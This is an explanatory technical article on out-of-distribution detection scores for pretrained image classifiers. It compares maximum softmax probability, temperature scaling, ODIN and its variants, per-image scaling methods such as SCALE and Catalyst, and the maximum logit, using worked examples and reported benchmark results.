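# Temperature scaling and the maximum logit as out-of-distribution scores for pretrained classifiers

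## Logits, softmax and the measurement of out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes on which a machine-learning model was trained. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A network trained to sort photographs into a fixed set of classes will also receive photographs of other things once it is in use, and a detector flags those so that a person or a fallback procedure can handle them. The term came into use in 2017, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021).

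The detectors that take the least compute need no further training. They compute one number from the outputs the classifier already produces and compare it with a cutoff. The oldest of them uses the classifier's highest probability. Temperature scaling divides the raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, while the maximum logit score uses the largest raw output directly.

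### From an image to a class

Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, and give it a photograph of a cat. The network's layers turn the pixels into a feature vector h, a list of numbers that summarises the image. In ResNet-18, a small image network common in this research, the list has 512 entries. One linear layer remains. For each class k it multiplies every entry of h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b_k:

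z_k = w_k · h + b_k

The number z_k is the logit of class k. It can be negative, and it has no fixed upper limit. Suppose the photograph yields logits of 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck. The softmax function converts the K logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The exponentials here are about 403.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which gives probabilities of 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is always the one with the largest logit because softmax preserves the order of the classes.

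When the same network receives a photograph of an airplane, softmax still produces probabilities for cat, dog and truck that sum to one, leaving nothing for "none of these". Probabilities near one third each would be preferable, but ordinary training never rewards the network for producing them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network trained only to separate cats from dogs learns whatever features tell the two apart, so an airplane with some of those features can get a confident label while resembling neither animal. If the airplane's logits were 4, 1 and 0, softmax would label it a cat with 93.6% probability, almost the same as for the real cat, whose largest logit was 6.

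This reflects what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the training data. How much it matters when this assumption fails depends on the application. Their mildest example is a food classifier to which users upload selfies. They want a self-driving car to issue a warning and hand control to the driver when it encounters an object absent from its training data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes a medical model that diagnoses with high confidence even in difficult cases it should pass to a doctor, so those cases are not flagged and nobody reviews them.

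### New classes and changed appearances

An in-distribution (ID) input belongs to one of the training classes, and an OOD input belongs to none of them. For the three-class network, an airplane is an example of semantic shift because its class is new. In covariate shift, the class is known but its appearance has changed, as with a blurred cat or a cartoon cat. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, and a cartoon airplane would show both.

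Most work on OOD detection aims to detect only semantic shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, counts a blurry dog as ID because a classifier should still label it a dog. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as a hospital that may want a model to refuse any scan that departs from its training data. However, a classifier's outputs are not well suited to this stricter task because, as Li and colleagues point out, designers build image networks to keep their predictions the same when an image's appearance changes.

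OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training classes. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, has classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a photograph of an apple is near-OOD because it also shows a single object in the same style, while an image of a printed digit is far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues sort whole datasets into near and far groups, partly by content and partly by measured difficulty.

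Four ID datasets recur in the experiments. The accuracies are those Zhang and colleagues report for ResNet-18, and for the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K.

- CIFAR-10: 10 classes of colour images 32 pixels square, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing; accuracy 95%.
- CIFAR-100: the same image size and the same counts, spread over 100 classes; accuracy 77%.
- ImageNet-200: 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes, which keeps realistic photographs and cuts the computing cost; accuracy 86%.
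- ImageNet-1K: 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training photographs, many of the classes visually close to one another; accuracy 76%.

### The softmax baseline

A post-hoc detector uses a trained classifier without changing its weights. Yang and colleagues consider this an advantage in production, where retraining can take too many resources to be practical. The detector gives each input x a score S(x), with higher scores meaning more familiar inputs. It accepts x if S(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a chosen threshold, and otherwise rejects x as OOD. Some papers score unfamiliarity instead, which only reverses the sign.

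Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the score that later work treats as the baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

S_MSP(x) = max_k p_k

The cat photograph above scores 0.946. They justified the score empirically. In image, text and speech models, they found that correctly classified inputs tend to have a higher MSP than misclassified or OOD inputs, so a low MSP suggests that an input may be one or the other.

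When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its highest probability averaged 91%, which is absurd as a measure of confidence. They attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that the network itself also contributes if it is built from ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear. As an input moves further out in one direction, it eventually stays within a single linear piece, where the gaps between logits generally grow without limit and softmax approaches certainty. Pixel values are bounded, so no image can move arbitrarily far, and the result warns of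 a possible problem with images more than it describes how the network treats them.

MSP still partly worked as a detector in the noise experiment, because a random test digit scored higher than a random noise image about 90% of the time. A detector only needs to rank ID inputs above OOD inputs, and it can do this even when the probabilities themselves are misleading. With CIFAR-10 as ID and photographs of scenes as OOD, the ID image scored higher in about 95% of such comparisons. The ranking was much worse for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs. The ID word scored higher only 61% of the time, and the tagger's highest probability on the weblog words averaged 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually close to the training text, which makes them an early example of what is now called near-OOD data.

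Scores computed from logits alone, including the two alternatives to MSP, can use only the information that the logits retain. The last layer maps the feature vector h to K logits, and anything in h that does not affect them is lost. *CORE* (2026) calls this a blind spot. If an OOD image has the same logits as a confident ID image, no formula applied to the logits can tell them apart.

### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

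Plain accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate and useless. Researchers mostly report two other numbers, and ten scores are enough to work out both. Suppose five ID and five OOD inputs have these values of MSP:

| | Highest | | | | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
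| OOD inputs | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half, and is easier to compute this way. The five ID scores and five OOD scores form 25 pairs. The ID scores 0.99, 0.97 and 0.96 each exceed all five OOD scores, 0.85 exceeds four, and 0.60 exceeds two. The ID score is therefore higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. Chance is 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%.

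*In or Out?* (2023) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Accepting four of the five ID inputs would reach only 80%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.60 to accept the fifth. That threshold also accepts three of the five OOD inputs (0.95, 0.70 and 0.65), so FPR95 is 60%.

A single ID input set that threshold. If its score rose from 0.60 to 0.80, AUROC would rise from 84% to 92% and FPR95 would fall from 60% to 20%. In a real test set of thousands of images, no single image matters this much, but the least confident 5% of the ID data still determines the threshold. Those images need not be strange. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were markedly less certain about ImageNet-1K photographs for which human annotators had found more than one valid label than about other ID images. When they compared these photographs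 alone with images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes outside ImageNet-1K, AUROC was only around 60%.

Li and colleagues see this as evidence of a mismatch that no choice of score can fix. A logit-based score measures uncertainty about which known label fits, but OOD detection requires establishing whether any known label fits. These differ when an ID image is ambiguous or an OOD image gets a confident label. Across 14 models with ImageNet-1K as ID, they report an average FPR95 above 60% for logit-based scores, including MSP and the maximum logit. This means that a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts most OOD images on average. Their argument implies a limit on how well these scores can perform, but it doesn't establish which score comes closest to that limit. The paper also concedes that simple scores such as MSP remain highly competitive on benchmarks.

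### Two conventions for FPR95

The definition above treats ID as the positive class, as do *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive in OpenOOD v1.5, and the metrics code of the pytorch-ood library does the same. Under that convention, the threshold must catch 95% of the OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly rejects as OOD.

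In the example, catching all five OOD inputs means rejecting everything that scores 0.95 or less. This also rejects two ID inputs (0.85 and 0.60), so the detector's FPR95 is 40% with OOD as the positive class, compared with 60% with ID as the positive class. Raising the lowest ID score from 0.60 to 0.80 cut the ID-positive figure to 20%, but it leaves the OOD-positive figure at 40% because the highest-scoring OOD inputs set the threshold in that version.

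*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another and switch between the conventions without noting it. Some papers report the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate, which is one minus FPR95 and has the same ambiguity. AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the positive class and flipping the sign of the score leaves it unchanged. The example gives 84% either way. FPR95 under one convention can't be converted to FPR95 under the other, so anyone comparing figures from two papers has to check which class each counted as positive and, if they differ, go back to the raw scores.

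## Temperature scaling as a detection score

Temperature scaling adds one division to the softmax baseline. Before the softmax, it divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

The detection score is the highest of these probabilities, S_T(x) = max_k p_k(T). Setting T = 1 gives MSP. The procedure is short:

1. Run the image through the classifier once and keep the K logits.
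2. Divide each logit by T.
3. Apply softmax and take the highest probability.
4. Accept the image as ID if that probability is at least τ.

A temperature T above 1 shrinks the gaps between the logits and brings the probabilities closer together. As T grows without limit, every probability approaches 1/K. The threshold τ therefore has to change whenever T does.

### The label stays the same but the ranking can change

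Dividing the logits by a positive temperature T doesn't change their order, so the predicted class is the same at every T. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as preserving the ranking of predictions, which is why temperature scaling can't reduce accuracy. That ranking is the order of the classes for one image, but detection depends on how scores rank across images, which T can change.

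The airplane from the earlier example had logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck. Suppose the same network assigns logits of 6, 4 and −2 to a photograph of a cat that looks a little like a dog.

| Highest probability | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat that resembles a dog (ID) | 88.1% | 72.1% | 53.4% | 33.44% |
| Airplane (OOD) | 93.6% | 73.6% | 50.0% | 33.41% |

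At T = 1, the score depends almost entirely on the gap between the top two logits. This gap is 2 for the cat and 3 for the airplane, so the airplane scores higher. At T = 5, the truck logit also matters. It is 8 below the top logit for the cat but only 4 below for the airplane, so the cat now scores higher. The two scores are very close at T = 1000, but detection depends only on their order. With only two classes, each image has a single gap between logits, so changing the temperature cannot reorder the images.

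To calibrate a classifier, researchers look for a modest temperature T that makes its probabilities accurate. ODIN uses the same formula with a very large T to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution images, regardless of whether the probabilities are accurate.

### Calibrated temperature

If a classifier is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern networks are often poorly calibrated. They grouped predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. This average, the expected calibration error, was 16.5% for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, and the network was overconfident. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all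 its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident.

That loss is the negative log-likelihood, and the same quantity serves to choose T. With the network's weights fixed, the fit finds the T that minimises

L(T) = −[log p_y1(T) + … + log p_yn(T)]

over n held-out ID images, where p_yi(T) is the probability of the correct label for image i. A two-class example shows how this works. Suppose the two logits always differ by 3 and the larger one is correct for 80% of the held-out images. At T = 1, the network's confidence is 95.3% and the average loss is 0.65 per image. At T = 5, its confidence is 64.6%, which is too low, and the loss is 0.56. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.50 at T = 3 / ln 4, or about 2.16, where confidence is exactly 80%.

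Calibrating an overconfident network requires a T above 1, usually a low single-digit number. The sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* starts its search at 1.5. The search is fast because T is the only parameter to fit. Guo and colleagues needed about 10 iterations, which take a fraction of a second on ordinary hardware. They fit T on 5,000 held-out images for each CIFAR dataset and 25,000 for ImageNet.

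On CIFAR-100, this reduced the ResNet's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. The error fell from 4.6% to 0.8% for the same architecture on CIFAR-10, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. More flexible corrections did no better overall. When Guo and colleagues fitted a separate multiplier for each class, the multipliers were almost equal. A full matrix of multipliers overfitted the held-out images and increased the CIFAR-100 calibration error to 25.5%.

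Fitting the temperature involves no OOD images. It matches confidence to accuracy on ID data and assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution, so any improvement in detection is a side effect. The improvement is small on ImageNet-1K, where *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that calibrated temperature raised the AUROC of MSP by about one percentage point for near-OOD images and two for far-OOD images.

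### ODIN

Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant introduced ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They usually set the temperature T to 1000. The highest probability from a ten-class network is then barely above 10%, which makes it useless as a measure of confidence, but ranking images by it can still help detect those that are out-of-distribution.

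ODIN also changes each image slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇_x log S_T(x))

The gradient ∇_x log S_T(x) gives the direction in which to move each pixel value to increase the score. The two minus signs cancel, so each pixel value moves by a small amount ε in that direction. ODIN runs the original image through the network, backpropagates to get the gradient, and then runs the altered image through the network to get its score. This requires an extra forward pass and a backward pass. The predicted class still comes from the original image.

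The idea for ODIN's input perturbation comes from adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network misclassify them. ODIN raises the probability of the class the network already predicts, so it doesn't need the correct label, whose probability an attacker would lower.

This step improves detection only if ID scores rise by more than OOD scores. For a small ε, the logarithm of the score rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. Liang and colleagues found that ID images tended to have larger gradients than OOD images with the same score, so the step raised their scores more. If ε is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

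The best-known result Liang and colleagues reported in 2017 is for DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers, with CIFAR-10 as ID. The OOD images were random 32×32-pixel crops from TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. With ID as the positive class, FPR95 fell from 34.7% for MSP to 4.3% for ODIN, and AUROC rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. They presented this as a new state of the art.

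Other combinations improved less. On the same pair of datasets, the false positive rate of a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with fewer but wider layers, fell from 38.9% to 23.4%, and its AUROC rose only from 92.9% to 94.2%. For a DenseNet with CIFAR-100 as ID, the false positive rate fell from 67.8% to 17.3% on cropped TinyImageNet, but only from 82.2% to 44.3% on a resized version. The gains almost disappeared when the OOD images came from classes held out of CIFAR-100.

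### What temperature contributes without the perturbation

Liang and colleagues also varied T with no perturbation. Detection improved as T increased and levelled off above about T = 100, because at large T the ranking of inputs settles into the order of the average gap between the largest logit and the others. They explain the improvement with an example similar to the cat example above. For a CIFAR-10 image of a dog, DenseNet's dog logit was close to its cat logit but far above its car and truck logits. A TinyImageNet crop also had one large logit, but its other logits were close together.

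Comparing ODIN's tuned settings roughly separates the gains from temperature scaling and input perturbation. Tuning ODIN for DenseNet on crops from LSUN, a dataset of scene photographs, gave T = 1000 and ε = 0 as the best setting. The scores for that setting on other datasets should therefore show the effect of temperature alone. Tuning on any of the other datasets also gave T = 1000, but with a perturbation of ε = 0.0014. The table gives FPR95 for DenseNet with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset.

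| OOD images | MSP | T = 1000 alone | T = 1000 with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped TinyImageNet | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Resized TinyImageNet | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| Cropped LSUN | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| Resized LSUN | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN (resized scenes) | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

Temperature scaling accounts for 28.1 of the 30.4 percentage points of improvement in the best-known result. Adding the perturbation roughly halves the remaining errors on the three resized datasets but worsens results on cropped LSUN. On the Wide ResNet, temperature scaling alone reduced FPR95 on cropped TinyImageNet from 38.9% to 27.1%, and adding the perturbation reduced it to 23.4%. A single forward pass is therefore enough to get most of the improvement in these experiments.

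### Objections to the ODIN experiments

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's two settings, temperature and perturbation size, on images from the same OOD datasets they used for testing. For each dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They then tested on the remaining images. MSP has no settings to tune, so it had no such advantage. Someone deploying a classifier usually doesn't know what kinds of OOD image it will receive and can't collect a sample of them for tuning.

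Liang and colleagues reported in an appendix that the choice of tuning set appears to matter little. They tuned on one dataset and tested on another, using CIFAR-10 networks. For DenseNet, six of the seven tuning sets produced the same results. Tuning on the seventh, cropped LSUN, raised FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below the 40.7% for MSP. Even random noise worked reasonably well as a tuning set. The Wide ResNet's FPR95 on cropped TinyImageNet was 26.5% after tuning on Gaussian noise and 23.4% after tuning on images from TinyImageNet.

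This is a good reply for CIFAR-10 networks, but the settings were less stable for CIFAR-100. With DenseNet, tuning on any of the photographic OOD datasets gave T = 1000, while tuning on either kind of noise gave T = 1, which is no temperature scaling. Noise was so easy to detect after the perturbation that several settings may have worked almost equally well, but anyone who tuned only on noise could still have left out temperature scaling.

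Liang and colleagues made the resized datasets by shrinking whole TinyImageNet and LSUN photographs to 32 pixels square. Shrinking an image without smoothing it first leaves jagged edges and speckle, and the resized files have artefacts of this kind that CIFAR photographs lack. A detector may respond to these artefacts rather than to the unfamiliar classes. Both MSP and ODIN were tested on the same files, so the comparison between them was fair, but the size of ODIN's gain may differ on clean photographs.

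Artefacts from shrinking can't explain the 4.3% result, which used cropped images. But the crops show only a small part of a scene, whereas a CIFAR image usually shows a whole object. Liang and colleagues measured the statistical distance between each dataset and CIFAR-100 and found about 0.4 for the cropped sets and 0.09 to 0.12 for the resized ones. The cropped sets were therefore the easier test, and the most widely quoted figure for ODIN comes from one of them.

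### Generalized ODIN

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, removed the need to tune on OOD images. They argue that the range of possible OOD images is too large for any sample to cover, so whichever sample a researcher picks can bias the detector. They fix T at 1000 and choose the perturbation size from ID validation images alone:

ε* = the ε that maximises the sum of S(x̃) over the ID validation images

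They try only six values of ε, from 0.0025 to 0.08, and need no class labels. They reason that an ε that greatly increases ID scores should be enough to separate them from OOD scores. The procedure never checks how much OOD scores rise, so it relies on Liang and colleagues' observation that ID images have larger gradients.

Generalized ODIN also makes a change that requires training. It computes each logit as a quotient:

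z_k = h_k(x) / g(x)

The numerator h_k(x) measures how well the image matches class k. The denominator g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that an added layer computes from the feature vector, so it acts as a temperature that varies by image. Hsu and colleagues motivate this with conditional probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an image is ID and a 9% chance that it is both ID and a cat. An ordinary classifier's output is conditional on the image being ID, so it gives only the ratio of the two, a 90% probability of cat. Dividing h_k(x) by g(x) is meant to let the network learn the two probabilities separately. The detector then uses either g(x) or the largest h_k(x) as its score. Hsu and colleagues note that this structure encourages the two parts to take on these meanings but doesn't guarantee it, since nothing in the training forces them to.

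*Generalized ODIN* reports significant improvements over ODIN, but Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list mixed results. Averaged over six OOD datasets, Generalized ODIN's AUROC is lower than ODIN's with CIFAR-10 as ID (90.6% against 93.7%) and slightly higher with CIFAR-100 (85.2% against 84.5%). Generalized ODIN's quotient also loses the main practical advantage of temperature scaling, which is that it works on an already trained classifier.

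### Temperatures that vary by image

A post-hoc detector can also use a different scaling factor for each image by computing it from the network's internal values. It can then separate two images with identical logits, which no shared temperature can do because of the limitation *CORE* describes.

SCALE, the method Xu and colleagues propose, computes its factor from the feature vector. It adds up all the entries, or activations, and divides by the sum of the largest 15%:

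r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of activations above the 85th percentile)

SCALE multiplies the whole feature vector by exp(r), where r is the sum of all activations divided by the sum of the strongest 15%. It then computes the logits and takes their energy score, log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)], which is usually close to the largest logit. Two images could both have logits of 6, 3 and 1, while the strongest 15% of activations make up 40% of the total in the first image and 50% in the second. Then r is 2.5 for the first and 2 for the second, and the scaling factors are about 12.2 and 7.4. Ignoring the constants b_k, SCALE raises the largest logits to about 73 and 44, so a threshold can now separate the images. These factors correspond to temperatures of about 0.08 and 0.14.

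The method works if ID images get larger factors than OOD images. Xu and colleagues assume that activations follow a bell curve with negative values set to zero, and that ID activations have a higher mean relative to their spread. Under these assumptions, they show that ID images get larger factors over some range of percentiles, because their strongest activations make up a smaller share of the total. They also measured the factors for ImageNet and for iNaturalist, a collection of plant photographs, and found them well separated.

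Logit Scaling, from Djurisic and colleagues, uses nearly the same ratio as SCALE. It divides the sum of all activations by the sum of the top 5%, squares the result and multiplies the logits by it before computing the energy score. It does not change the feature vector, and it multiplies every logit by the same positive number, so the predicted class cannot change. SCALE multiplies the features but not the constants b_k, so it could reverse a close decision between two classes. However, Xu and colleagues report the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.18%, with and without SCALE.

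The two methods perform almost identically on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50. Both papers follow the OpenOOD v1.5 selection of near-OOD and far-OOD datasets.

| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| Calibrated temperature | 77.14% | 87.56% |
| Energy score | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| SCALE | 81.36% | 96.53% |
| Logit Scaling | 81.35% | 96.47% |

Xu and colleagues compare SCALE with calibrated temperature and say the crucial difference is SCALE's separate factor for each image. But SCALE also replaces the softmax probability with the energy score, so the plain energy score is a better baseline for judging the factor's effect. SCALE improves on that baseline by 5.5 percentage points for near-OOD images and 7.1 for far-OOD images, a much larger gain than calibrated temperature achieves over MSP. SCALE also requires choosing a percentile. Xu and colleagues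 checked their choice of 85 on OpenOOD's separate set of OOD validation images, so they didn't entirely avoid tuning on OOD data.

These gains don't carry over reliably to transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Djurisic and colleagues compared both methods on ImageNet-1K with a different set of four OOD datasets, two of which, iNaturalist and Textures, are also in the far-OOD group above. On ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, the average AUROC was 49.3% for SCALE, about the same as chance, 75.3% for Logit Scaling and 81.8% for MSP. Logit Scaling beat MSP on one of the four transformers, Swin-S, by 84.9% to 83.8%. The methods have difficulty partly because the ratio is designed for activations that are never negative, as in a ResNet, while a transformer's can be. Djurisic and colleagues set negative values to zero before computing their factor, which helped. They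 suggest that transformer features are also less structured, which makes ID and OOD images harder to tell apart.

Catalyst looks one step further back in the network. In a convolutional network such as ResNet, each entry of the feature vector is the average of a small grid of values called a channel, and averaging discards how much the values vary and how high they peak. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, take the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each channel, cap any extreme values, and add the results over all channels to get a factor γ. They multiply the finished score by this factor:

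S*(x) = γ(x) · S(x)

γ acts after the logits have become a score, so it is not strictly a temperature and can be combined with almost any detector. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, multiplying the energy score by the version of γ based on channel means reduced average FPR95 from 57.5% to 28.4%. SCALE reached 21.9% in the same tests. Catalyst beat SCALE only when combined with ReAct, which caps unusually large activations. Together they reached 17.0%. The 22% reduction in the paper's abstract is the relative difference between 21.9% and 17.0%.

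Hassan and colleagues chose the cap using noisy copies of ID images, which avoided tuning on real OOD images. They tested only convolutional networks, and their gains over SCALE were marginal when CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 formed a near-OOD pair. Adding γ to the score instead of multiplying by it reached similar peak performance but was more sensitive to the cap. Even on its own, γ detected OOD images better than the energy score when it was based on the standard deviation or maximum. Much of Catalyst's advantage therefore seems to come from the extra information in the channels, and less from using it to scale the score.

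## The maximum logit as a detection score

The maximum logit score leaves out the softmax and uses the largest logit itself:

S_max(x) = max_k z_k

Computing the maximum logit takes one pass through the classifier. It has no parameters to fit, so the detector's fitting function in pytorch-ood does nothing. The library computes the score in one line of code and reverses the sign so that higher scores mean less familiar inputs.

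In the earlier example, a cat that looks a little like a dog had logits of 6, 4 and −2, and an airplane had logits of 4, 1 and 0. MSP ranked the airplane above the cat, and only a higher temperature corrected the order. The maximum logit ranks the cat first without any temperature adjustment, because the cat scores 6 and the airplane scores 4.

Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature T doesn't change how well the maximum logit detects out-of-distribution images. With T = 5, the two scores fall from 6 and 4 to 1.2 and 0.8, and every other image's score is also divided by 5. The ranking of the images stays the same, so AUROC and FPR95 do too. A factor that varies by image, as in SCALE or Logit Scaling, can change the ranking.

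### Classifiers with hundreds of classes

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the score under the name MaxLogit, without claiming that the formula was mathematically innovative. They argue that earlier research missed its value by testing on small datasets. With CIFAR-10 as ID, they report a mean AUROC of 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for the maximum logit, a difference too small to give anyone a reason to switch.

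Hendrycks and colleagues then tested ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1K and on Places365, a large dataset of scene photographs. Replacing the maximum softmax probability with the maximum logit raised mean AUROC from 85.2% to 87.2% with ImageNet-1K as ID and from 76.0% to 85.8% with Places365 as ID. FPR95, with OOD as the positive class, fell from 41.3% to 35.8% for ImageNet-1K and from 53.0% to 36.6% for Places365. They attribute the difference to visually similar classes, which split the probability when an ID image could belong to several of them.

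Three of the OOD datasets are synthetic. Gaussian noise draws each pixel from a bell curve, Rademacher noise sets each pixel at random to one of two extreme values, and Blobs contains computer-generated shapes. The others are photographs of textures or scenes, including Places69, whose scene classes don't appear in Places365. The table gives AUROC for each dataset.

| OOD images | ImageNet-1K, MSP | ImageNet-1K, maximum logit | Places365, MSP | Places365, maximum logit |
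|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| Rademacher noise | 89% | 98% | 89% | 93% |
| Blobs | 80% | 79% | 72% | 98% |
| Textures | 80% | 87% | 65% | 79% |
| LSUN | 75% | 77% | – | – |
| Places365 | 79% | 83% | – | – |
| Places69 | – | – | 61% | 64% |

The six MSP results for ImageNet-1K average 83.8%, not the reported 85.2%. Steven Basart's dissertation, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), gives a mean of 84.6% for what appears to be the same experiment. The maximum logit's mean is about 87% in every version, so it outperforms MSP on ImageNet-1K by between 2 and 3.5 percentage points.

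The larger gain on Places365 depends heavily on Blobs, where AUROC rose by 26 points. Without Blobs, the average gain falls from about 10 points to 6. Places69 is the most realistic of the five tests because both the ID and OOD images are ordinary photographs of scenes. On Places69, AUROC rose by only 3 points, and FPR95 worsened from 88% to 89%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried comparing an image's softmax probabilities with a template for each class. Each template is the average of the probabilities for all validation images that the network assigns to that class, and the score is the distance from a new image's probabilities to the closest template. This method's mean AUROC was 88.7% on ImageNet-1K and 85.8% on Places365. They preferred the maximum logit because it performed about as well and needed no validation images.

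"Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings" leaves ODIN out of its main comparison because ODIN tunes its settings on OOD images, but an appendix combines ODIN with the maximum logit. This raised mean AUROC by 1.6 points to 88.8% on ImageNet-1K and by 0.7 points to 86.5% on Places365. The gains must come from ODIN's change to the image, since a fixed temperature doesn't change how the maximum logit ranks images.

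For the published version of the paper, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022) built Species, a harder OOD dataset for testing networks trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 22,000 classes. Species contains over 700,000 photographs of more than a thousand species absent from ImageNet-21K. Some researchers had tested such networks with CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, even though more than 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10.

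On Species, mean AUROC rose from 54.6% with MSP to 63.2% with the maximum logit for a ResNet-style network, and from 53.7% to 61.9% for a vision transformer. These are large gains from a baseline close to chance. For the ResNet-style network, the maximum logit reached 76.8% on fungi but only 50.0% on mammals. On mammals, the maximum logit scored lower than MSP for two networks, with 47.5% against 47.6% for the transformer and 46.3% against 48.1% for a third network. These results contradict Hendrycks and colleagues' statement that the maximum logit beat MSP on every OOD dataset.

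In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) combine the maximum logit with some of the next largest logits, choosing which ones to include for each model. They report that this reduced FPR95 on ImageNet-1K by 6.73% compared with the maximum logit alone.

### Images with several labels

Softmax makes classes compete for a total probability of one, which suits photographs of a single object. A multi-label classifier can assign several labels to the same photograph, such as dog and person. It converts each logit into a probability separately, using the sigmoid function:

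p_k = 1 / [1 + exp(−z_k)]

The sigmoid always increases with the logit, so an image with a larger maximum logit than another also has a larger maximum probability, whatever the other logits are. The two scores therefore rank images identically, except for ties caused by rounding when probabilities are very close to 100%.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the maximum logit on PASCAL VOC and COCO, two datasets of everyday scenes with 20 and 80 object classes. They used a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-1K and retrained it for each dataset. The OOD images came from 20 other classes, such as dolphin, croissant and bamboo, all chosen to avoid overlap with the ImageNet-1K classes too. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 90.9% on PASCAL VOC and 90.3% on COCO. The local outlier factor, which compares how densely packed an image's features are with those of its neighbours, had 68.4% and 70.2%.

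They also applied softmax to the multi-label logits to compute MSP. This reduced AUROC to 74.2% on PASCAL VOC and 70.7% on COCO, where the loss was 19.6 points. To see why, suppose a photograph of a dog and a person has logits of 4 for dog, 4 for person and −3 for car. Softmax splits the probability between the two correct labels, so MSP is only 50%. An OOD photograph with logits of −1, −5 and −6 gets an MSP of 97.6%, even though the sigmoid gives its most likely label a probability of 27%.

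The 19.6-point loss therefore measures the harm from using softmax where it isn't appropriate. The largest sigmoid probability would have matched the maximum logit, so the loss isn't evidence that logits are better than probabilities.

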